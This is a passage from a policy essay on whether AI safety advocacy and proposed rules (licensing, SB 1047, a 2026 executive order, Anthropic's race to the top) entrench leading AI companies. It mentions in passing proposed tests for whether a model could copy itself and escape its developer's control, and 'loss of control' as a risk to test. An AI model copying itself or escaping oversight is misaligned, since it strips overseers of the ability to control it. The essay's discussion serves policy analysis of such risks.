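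Some of Anthropic's staff accept much of this. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he thought it was trying its best. So the two men disagreed less about the risk than about whether a worried researcher should help the company.

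Warnings may also encourage governments to race. If AI will be powerful enough to endanger everyone, a government may conclude that it must build it before its enemies do. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safety oversight and winning the race. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, argued similarly in September 2026 when he said that America could not pause because China would not. But it is hard to blame safety advocates for this, since governments have plenty of other reasons to want the best technology.

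Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that safety researchers did much of the work that made today's AI possible. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors, partly on the argument that safety research needed more capable models. Colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they saw as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. It also made models much easier to use, and ChatGPT used it. Geoffrey Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, which had paid little attention to language models, and helped start its first large one in 2020. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment.

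Much of this rests on Ngo's memory and his reading of other people's motives. He withdrew one criticism of Amodei after seeing more evidence. He also notes that Paul Christiano, the researcher whose ideas he discusses most, says he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The argument over whether to work with the companies dates back almost to OpenAI's founding. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that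 worked only on reducing risk.

A month later, the blogger Ben Hoffman drew a different conclusion in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, namely the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, which did not build frontier models, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017), an eighth of what it had given OpenAI.

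Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant partly supports Hoffman. The funder acknowledged that OpenAI had significant other funding, and hoped that working with a leading developer would make safety research more respectable. Each organization could thus lend the other credibility. The funder also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made the endorsement less independent, but they do not show that the grant was a mistake.

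Defenders describe the board seat as a cheap opportunity to influence an important company. A contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalls that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, would not have minded if the offer had been refused. According to another comment there, it is hard to establish what any board member changed. That is fair, but it means there is little evidence for or against the grant's main justification. The board's formal power may also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, after the grant's term had ended, and he returned with the support of most of the staff.

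The same disagreement came up again in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In a comment on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Ngo objected that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity.

### What would have happened otherwise

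People who join or fund a frontier developer often say that someone else would have built the technology anyway. If so, a careful builder adds little danger and may remove some. Ngo replies that the most likely "someone else" was often another safety-minded researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic using the same excuse. Each may have been right that the others would go ahead, but they could have agreed to hold back.

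A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose that a safety-branded company's entry speeds up the race and raises the chance of catastrophe by *a* percentage points. Suppose also that the company has a probability *p* of winning, and that its care would then lower the chance by *c* points. The overall change is:

change in risk = a − (p × c)

If the company has a one-in-three chance of winning and its care is worth 6 points, its entry reduces the risk only if the extra racing adds less than 2 points. Nobody knows *a* or *c*. The calculation also leaves out any influence the company's example has on its rivals, which Anthropic hopes for when it speaks of a race to the top.

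Economic theory gives some reason to expect *a* to be positive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival, which is roughly the kind of split the model describes. But Anthropic also attracted new investment, so the pool did not stay fixed.

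The best evidence that other companies would have built the technology is how close their models came to the leaders'. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, uses Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. By then, a promise of restraint among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have had to include Meta and xAI or allow for them.

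However, those models were easier to build because ChatGPT had already shown what was possible and drawn billions of dollars into the field. They are therefore much weaker evidence of what would have happened in 2019. DeepMind's lack of interest in early language models suggests that individual researchers affected the timing. Ngo himself thinks others could have produced large language models without OpenAI, since computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. The main uncertainty is how much sooner the models arrived because of safety researchers, and whether anyone would have used the extra years well.

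Even the importance of a single technique is hard to establish. Christiano has argued that human feedback was not very important to ChatGPT, because training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. In response, Ngo cites an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the output of a model trained with feedback to that of a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger. The evaluator Beth Barnes cautions that the smaller model may have learned the tastes of those particular raters. Even if the technique did matter, the experiment cannot show how soon another company would have discovered it.

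Christiano has also defended early progress by arguing that delay creates an "overhang", a stock of unused ideas, money or computing power that someone could later exploit all at once. Gradual progress might give society more time to adapt. Ngo thinks the effect usually runs the other way, because earlier work lets people do more later. He also says the theory has become impossible to refute, since its defenders can always imagine a history that went worse.

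Rivals' internal plans from before and after a safety-branded company's major releases would be better evidence, because they would show whether the releases changed budgets or schedules. Records of the job offers that the company's recruits turned down would also help, but most of this material is confidential. Restraint is also hard to observe, as a researcher from the group ACS pointed out in reply to Ngo. In early 2023 the group thought of ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning, and chose not to pursue them. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

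Anthropic's decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT is a rare visible case of restraint, and Ngo praises it. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. One could conclude that restraint by a single company is futile, or that safety-minded people at one company undid the restraint of those at another.

Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. One can judge whether people have this tendency by comparing what they said with what they did. He therefore asks them to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Open Philanthropy did part of this in 2017 when it published the questions by which it would judge the grant, including whether OpenAI had become "a significant positive force" for reducing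 risk.

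## The view that safety rules restrain the largest companies

Defenders of safety rules reply to Howard and Sacks that legislators can exempt small developers by setting a threshold of training computation, spending or revenue below which a rule does not apply.

Amodei made this case in August 2026 in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. *Taxi Driver* (2026), a commentary on the exchange, summarises Baker as believing that AI is too dangerous to centralise, and Anthropic as supposedly believing it is too dangerous to distribute. Amodei called this a false choice, and wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. One example was SB 53, a 2025 California transparency law that Anthropic supported, with a cut-off of $500 million. He also wanted the government to test the most capable models more rigorously than the rest.

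Salop and Scheffman's model of rivals' costs supports his argument. If a rule exempts small competitors, ΔMC in their formula is zero, so the price doesn't change and the dominant firm pays the bill without a higher price to offset it. A high cut-off also weakens the complaint that duties apply as soon as a start-up becomes a serious competitor. The $2 million compliance bill in the earlier example would be only 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million.

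A threshold can still be in the wrong place. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warned that the frontier moves so fast that a fixed limit on models will eventually cover smaller firms that cannot comply. If the price of computation fell by 30 per cent a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years, but it would still exceed a limit set in computation. Ball also noted that many thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main run.

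He would therefore regulate the company rather than the model. A revenue threshold comes closer to this, but a start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a dangerous model and remain exempt.

### Who opposes the rules

Most of the largest AI companies have not wanted safety rules, though one would expect them to if the rules protected them. Some of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* described industry attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source software and raising its computation thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company looking for a regulatory moat should usually want lower thresholds, so that the rules also cover its less advanced rivals. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviewees may have been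 more suspicious of industry than most. Even so, most of them did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Amodei recalled in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry was still pushing for federal law to displace state laws, known as preemption, with no federal approach in sight.

In his paper, Ball similarly described the wider technology industry as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He was arguing against a central AI regulator, and he accepted that regulated firms often shape rules to suit themselves. But he was at least as worried that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might use the regulator to hold back a technology that threatens their work, for example by demanding that a licensed professional review whatever an AI system produces.

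Ball offers thin evidence for the observation. He cites the legal scholar Lina Khan's account of how Amazon grew by getting around existing antitrust law. Amazon is one company in a different business, and Ball was writing before Anthropic asked for binding tests.

Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, which the journalist Casey Newton wrote during the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, argues more modestly that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. Newton noted that even challengers to the leading companies were asking governments to step in. He had thought President Biden's executive order on AI treated the industry gently, but learned that many in the industry disagreed. He explained their view by imagining that the hammer had just been invented. Critics want every buyer to get a licence, while the hammer industry would rather sell to anyone and have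 the law punish assault.

Newton admitted that the analogy was too glib, and it fails mainly because of scale. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law covers only how AI is used, the police have to pursue each fraud separately, and the developer has little or no obligation to prevent the next 10,000.

A lack of regulation would not necessarily spread power more widely either. Amodei argues that AI concentrates power anyway, because the best models need so much computation, and that fair institutions can counteract this, as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. *Taxi Driver* concedes that capture can be severe, as in New York's taxi system, but adds that somebody still has to decide how to handle AI's risks, and that without public rules the leading companies will do so.

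### Aeroplanes and medicines

The simplest version of the moat argument relies on the premises that compliance costs money and that a large company can pay more easily than a small one. Both are true of nearly every safety rule, so the argument would also count against laws that few people want to repeal.

Aviation is a good test because the industry asked for regulation. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action. The act provided for pilots' licences, certificates of airworthiness and accident investigations. The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* adds that many people feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots. The law therefore had the support of both companies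 that wanted customers and a public that wanted fewer crashes. The R Street Institute objects that rules backed by such coalitions weigh most on small firms. That may well have been true in 1926, when a pilot with one old aeroplane would have found it harder than an airline to get a certificate, but it is a weak reason to let an uncertified aeroplane carry passengers.

Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes the scandal that led to pressure for drug regulation, in which patients died from a medicine that nobody had tested for toxicity. A year later, in 1938, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to review drugs before sale. Peltzman thinks that drug law favours large companies, and he is probably right. AI rules could also create moats, but the comparison shows that a moat should be weighed against the harm a rule prevents, and a small moat may be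 worth accepting.

Critics' better answer is that AI may not be ready for this kind of law. A basic test would have revealed that the medicine was poisonous. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposes compulsory outside tests for models above a threshold and a government power to block their release. But four months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had explained that tests often cannot settle whether a model has reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

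An official who had to base decisions on such evidence would need a lot of discretion, and the companies with the most expertise would have the most influence over how the official used that discretion. In his essay, Amodei also complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, and he asks for faster approval. A critic could fairly quote him to show what might happen to AI.

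### The race to the top

Anthropic also defends its place at the frontier by saying that its example makes other companies safer even where no law applies, which it calls the race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that competitors can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that responsible practices attract talented staff and so encourage other companies to match those practices, and that public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He does not use "race to the top" to mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

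His main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When recruits accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. This is plausible, since frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers. But this pressure works only for practices that job candidates can see and care about, and a rival may find it easier to appear to adopt X than to adopt it.

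Amodei admits to "a real tension". The leading company can pull the others up with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. With the company's influence on its rivals added, the previous section's calculation of extra racing (*a*) against the value of a careful winner (*p* × *c*) becomes:

change in risk = a − (p × c) − ((1 − p) × r)

Here *r* is the number of percentage points by which the company's example lowers the chance of catastrophe if a rival wins. If *r* is 1.5, the company in the earlier example could justify up to 3 points of extra racing instead of 2. Amodei's admission implies that *a* and *r* tend to grow together, so a bigger lead does not automatically improve the result.

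### Did other companies follow?

Most of the evidence for the race to the top comes from Anthropic. Amodei is the only source for the hiring effect, and it is also his judgement that Anthropic's record validates the strategy and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first voluntary policy to tie safeguards to test results. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that governments later began to require such documents. Williams and Freund confirm the adoption in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, where they count 11 companies that have followed.

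It is hard to say why other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish them. OpenAI's came out before the summit, but government pressure explains many of the later ones at least as well as Anthropic's example does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, points out in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that Meta took 17 months to publish its framework. He agrees that competition makes companies fix faults that upset their customers, but he thinks that pressure to be safer will not get every developer to adopt safe enough practices, and that the law must also set a minimum.

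The copying was also shallow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young field, and they measure only what companies wrote. But the median should be much closer to 54 per cent if companies were racing to match one another's best practices. For example, only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and the median score on that point was zero.

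Anthropic's example could also lower standards at other companies. The company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and Williams and Freund fear that others will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they welcome a new promise in the same policy to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable.

### What each view predicts

The three views predict different behaviour, which one can check against the record.

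| If this view is right | Companies should support | When safety costs them money, they should | Smaller developers should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules are moats | Strict laws, especially licensing | Pay, provided that their rivals suffer more | Struggle to comply, or leave the market |
| Safety talk is cover | Weak laws, or pledges instead of laws | Resist binding rules and drop costly pledges | Notice little change |
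| The advocacy is sincere and effective | Some laws that cost them more than their rivals | Accept some of the cost | Be largely exempt |

Some observations fit more than one row. If a frontier developer supports a transparency law with a high threshold, that counts against the moat view, but the company could either sincerely want regulation or want a weak law to prevent a stronger one. The cold reception that Terry describes for Amodei's proposals is also inconclusive, because competitors would dislike both a rule that entrenched Anthropic and a good rule that cost them money.

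OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 is similarly ambiguous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess companies. One would expect this from a company that mainly wanted to be rid of state laws, but preemption is also much easier to draft than a reliable test of a model.

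Karpf stresses that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company might want a slowdown that preserves its lead, but one that binds only the most capable models, as Amodei prefers, would restrict the leader most. Whether a slowdown would benefit the leader therefore depends largely on whether the companies behind it would have to slow down too.

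Broken pledges are the hardest to interpret. A company that never meant to keep a promise will drop it when it becomes expensive, but a sincere company may also drop it if its rivals have not followed its example. Whether the company then supports a law binding both it and its rivals would be better evidence of its sincerity.

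## Who wanted AI licensing, and who would have gained?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to consider licensing his own industry. He suggested that companies should need a licence, and should have to pass tests, to develop or release AI models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would introduce, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by outside experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

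Altman would have exempted most developers from licensing. He did not want to slow down start-ups, researchers or open-source projects, although he thought they might need some lighter rules. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. He thought a threshold based on training computation would be easiest, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching AGI, not for existing models. Licensing on those terms would have been a poor moat, because a start-up could have caught up with GPT-4 without a licence, while OpenAI would have been among the first to need one.

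Other parts of the transcript are better evidence for the critics. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman saw dangers but also benefits, since the government would have fewer frontier developers to watch. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. He may only have been polite, but a regulator staffed from his recommendations would be easy to capture. Around the same time, OpenAI was lobbying to soften the European Union's AI Act, so it did not want strict rules everywhere.

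The other two witnesses disagreed about licensing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic, wanted a review like the one for new drugs, in which a developer would have to persuade outside scientists that a model's benefits outweighed its harms. But he called regulatory capture an obvious danger, because the rules might keep out "the little players" and achieve nothing else. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for high-risk uses of AI. IBM was far larger than OpenAI but not a leader in frontier models, so a company's size alone does not predict whether it will ask for licensing.

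### Two plans from 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that provoked Howard's essay, followed in July. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. His co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and think-tank researchers. They called for safety standards and wanted governments to make developers report information about their models. Licensing was the strictest form of enforcement they discussed, but they thought it made sense only for the most dangerous activities, and only where milder approaches would not be enough. They warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

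Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing, went further in a legislative framework they published in September. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included partly to prevent capture. Congress did not enact the framework.

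The senators' outline set no threshold of size or computation, so a small facial-recognition company might have needed a licence that Altman's plan would not have required. The senators' plan would therefore probably have been harder on small developers than either Altman's plan or the one his staff helped write. Legislators who worry about many kinds of harm can accidentally create a moat that no company asked for.

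### How approval would work for a model

In the United States, a company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it tries a new drug on people. The company then runs trials and submits the results in an application, and the agency aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aeroplane after ground and flight tests, approves the factory, and can later ground the whole fleet. Both agencies keep collecting reports of accidents or side effects after approval.

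A similar regime for AI could begin by requiring permission to train. A developer planning a training run above the threshold would explain how it would protect the model's weights from theft and when it would stop if tests revealed a dangerous ability. An established company could point to its earlier runs, but a cautious official might ask a newcomer for much more evidence. This stage could protect incumbents more than any other, because a rival refused permission would have no model to test.

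Next, an agency or an approved outside body would test the finished model. Large companies gain if the compulsory tests are the ones they already run, or if applicants have to pay. Drug companies pay the government more than $4 million for a full application with clinical data, although a small company can request a waiver for its first application. A similar waiver for AI would cost little and remove some of the disadvantage for small companies.

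Licensing decisions would be harder for AI than for medicine. An official can weigh a drug's side effects against the disease it treats, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. This gives the official more discretion, which gives established companies more influence. Delay is also a problem because frontier developers now replace their best models every few months, so many models would be out of date by the time they passed a ten-month review. Congress could speed up reviews by exempting the agency from the usual administrative procedures, but those procedures also help rejected applicants find out why they were rejected and challenge the decision in court.

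Incumbents may gain again when they update a model. An aircraft manufacturer can amend the certificate of an existing aeroplane instead of certifying a new design. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, a descendant of a 1960s airliner, and two of them crashed within five months. An AI law with the same shortcut would let established companies win approval faster than newcomers, and perhaps less safely. Drug law has a shortcut that helps newcomers. Makers of generic drugs can enter the market cheaply by relying on the original manufacturer's trials. A start-up that builds on an approved AI model could likewise rely on the earlier tests, if its own training has not removed the safeguards.

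Finally, the authority could order a company to withdraw a model. This would hurt a company with only one model much more than a company with several.

### OpenAI retreats and Anthropic advances

When Altman returned to the Senate two years later, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier request for a licensing agency, since a licence nearly always slows a company down.

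The change has several possible explanations. The new administration openly opposed AI regulation, and a company that wanted its goodwill had reason to agree. Licensing had also become less valuable as a moat. By 2025 OpenAI had several close rivals that could afford to comply, and DeepSeek was publishing the weights of strong models in China, beyond the reach of an American licensing agency. A critic who thinks safety talk is a cover would add that a company risks little by requesting a law while Congress is unlikely to pass it. The two testimonies are consistent with all these explanations, so they are weak evidence of Altman's motives in 2023.

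Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company did not know what form the risks would take and feared that an early law would impose pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He says this had happened with its own voluntary policy, where unimportant requirements could take up 95 per cent of the effort. In 2025 the company therefore supported transparency laws, which would at least produce evidence. Amodei changed his mind about what was needed after Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, showed how dangerous frontier models could be if hackers used them.

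Amodei's June 2026 proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a government agency like the FAA or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to secure their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

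This is close to licensing, but under a true licensing law a company must wait for the authority's approval. Amodei describes a power to block release, but not training. If a company that passed its tests could go ahead unless the government objected, a slow official would do less harm to a start-up. But the start-up would still have to find a qualified tester, and testers might prioritise their largest customers. Private testers that depend on developers for their income might also be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. That would favour frontier developers by weakening the rule.

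Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would prompt new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not a company about to catch up with Anthropic.

### A "DMV for AI"

The accusations came in August. Gavin Baker, the investor who debated regulation with Amodei on X, had said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Kahn reports that Sacks later wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state departments of motor vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks argued that models would wait in long queues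 for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints.

Kahn replied by comparing AI companies to restaurants, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that OpenAI and Anthropic face fewer rules than a San Francisco sandwich shop. Big chains probably cope with the rules more easily than family businesses do, he argued, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with food safety laws. He also noted that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation is not the main reason the car industry has few manufacturers. Some of China's AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones.

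The restaurant comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. If only a handful of companies can afford to compete, losing one of them matters more. Sacks's DMV comparison has a different weakness, which is that a DMV licenses anybody who passes the test, however many drivers there already are. It wastes people's time, but it does not protect existing drivers from new ones the way the Civil Aeronautics Board protected existing airlines. Delay is therefore a good objection to Amodei's plan, but a separate one from regulatory capture.

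### A licence in all but name

Before Sacks complained about queues, two frontier developers had already been through something like one. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Their push for a shorter period is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry's leaders welcome long reviews, at least when the reviews apply mainly to them.

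The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Adam Conner quotes this clause in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) and reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

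OpenAI was next. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" for customers, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release on about 8 July. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concludes from the delay that the government had not singled Anthropic out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the two cases confirmed its author's earlier warning that the voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval.

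Conner argues that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single one created it, because the government was now deciding which standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. "De facto licensing" is a fair name for this. No law stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 in June, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models and would have been rash to refuse a request from the same government.

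The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), Conner's second Lawfare article, pointed out in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that officials had not hired the experts they needed and were running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

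Secret rules are especially bad for newcomers. OpenAI can call the officials who decide, but a start-up may not know whether its model is covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a compute or capability threshold, which would let start-ups know whether they are covered with little loss of security. The order may also create moats in other industries, because a security company that the government accepts as a trusted partner can use a powerful new model before its competitors can.

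### The advocate as the first target

The government forced Anthropic's best products off the market, which is strong evidence against the claim that the company already controlled American AI policy. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic was trying to achieve, because a company can seek a moat and fail to get it. Anthropic had also asked for a different policy, a law with outside tests, defined risks and safeguards against favouritism.

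The administration may have had other motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, an arbitrary system that acts after a release. It suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that this was not the whole explanation, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he points out that a president with this much discretion could hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Licensing would then create a moat for whichever company the government preferred, even if that company had never asked for regulation.

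Anthropic kept asking for binding rules after June, when a company that had hoped to profit from licensing might have regretted asking. But the withdrawals also gave Anthropic a selfish reason to continue. If officials can stop a release informally, a company is safer under a law that limits the grounds for doing so and lets the company appeal to a court. Conner, who has no model to sell, wants Congress to pass such a law, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review whenever a president restricts a model.

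The 19 days without its best models do not seem to have done Anthropic lasting damage. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August. At the May rate, it would have earned about $2.4 billion in 19 days, and it can have lost only part of that because the controls covered only two of its models. A start-up whose only model came under such controls would have had nothing to sell.

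## What California's SB 1047 showed

Congress never voted on a licensing law, so the best early test of how frontier developers react to binding rules came from California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophe and exposed them to penalties and lawsuits if they did not. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

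### What the bill required

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning it trained the finished model further on new data, took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

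The dollar figures partly address Ball's worry about fixed thresholds, because a training run that becomes cheap enough is no longer covered. An early draft, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also covered models that performed similarly to a 10²⁶-operation model, so a start-up with a cheap and clever method might have had to comply. By the summer, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

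Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for danger. The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and similar damage caused by a model acting with little human supervision.

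The bill required an outside auditor to check a company's compliance every year from 2026. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general, and the company had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. The bill barred companies from retaliating against employees who took their concerns to the state. Cloud companies had to identify any customer who used enough computation to train a covered model.

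In the bill's final wording, the shutdown duty applied only to training and to models and copies that the developer controlled. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had complained that an earlier draft also covered models outside the developer's control, a duty that nobody who publishes a model's weights could fulfil.

The attorney general would enforce the law in court. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a judge to order a company to stop the violation.

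Under SB 1047, a developer would have decided for itself whether its model was safe enough to release, and the state would have had to go to court to contest the decision. The bill required no license, so a newcomer would not have had to wait for approval.

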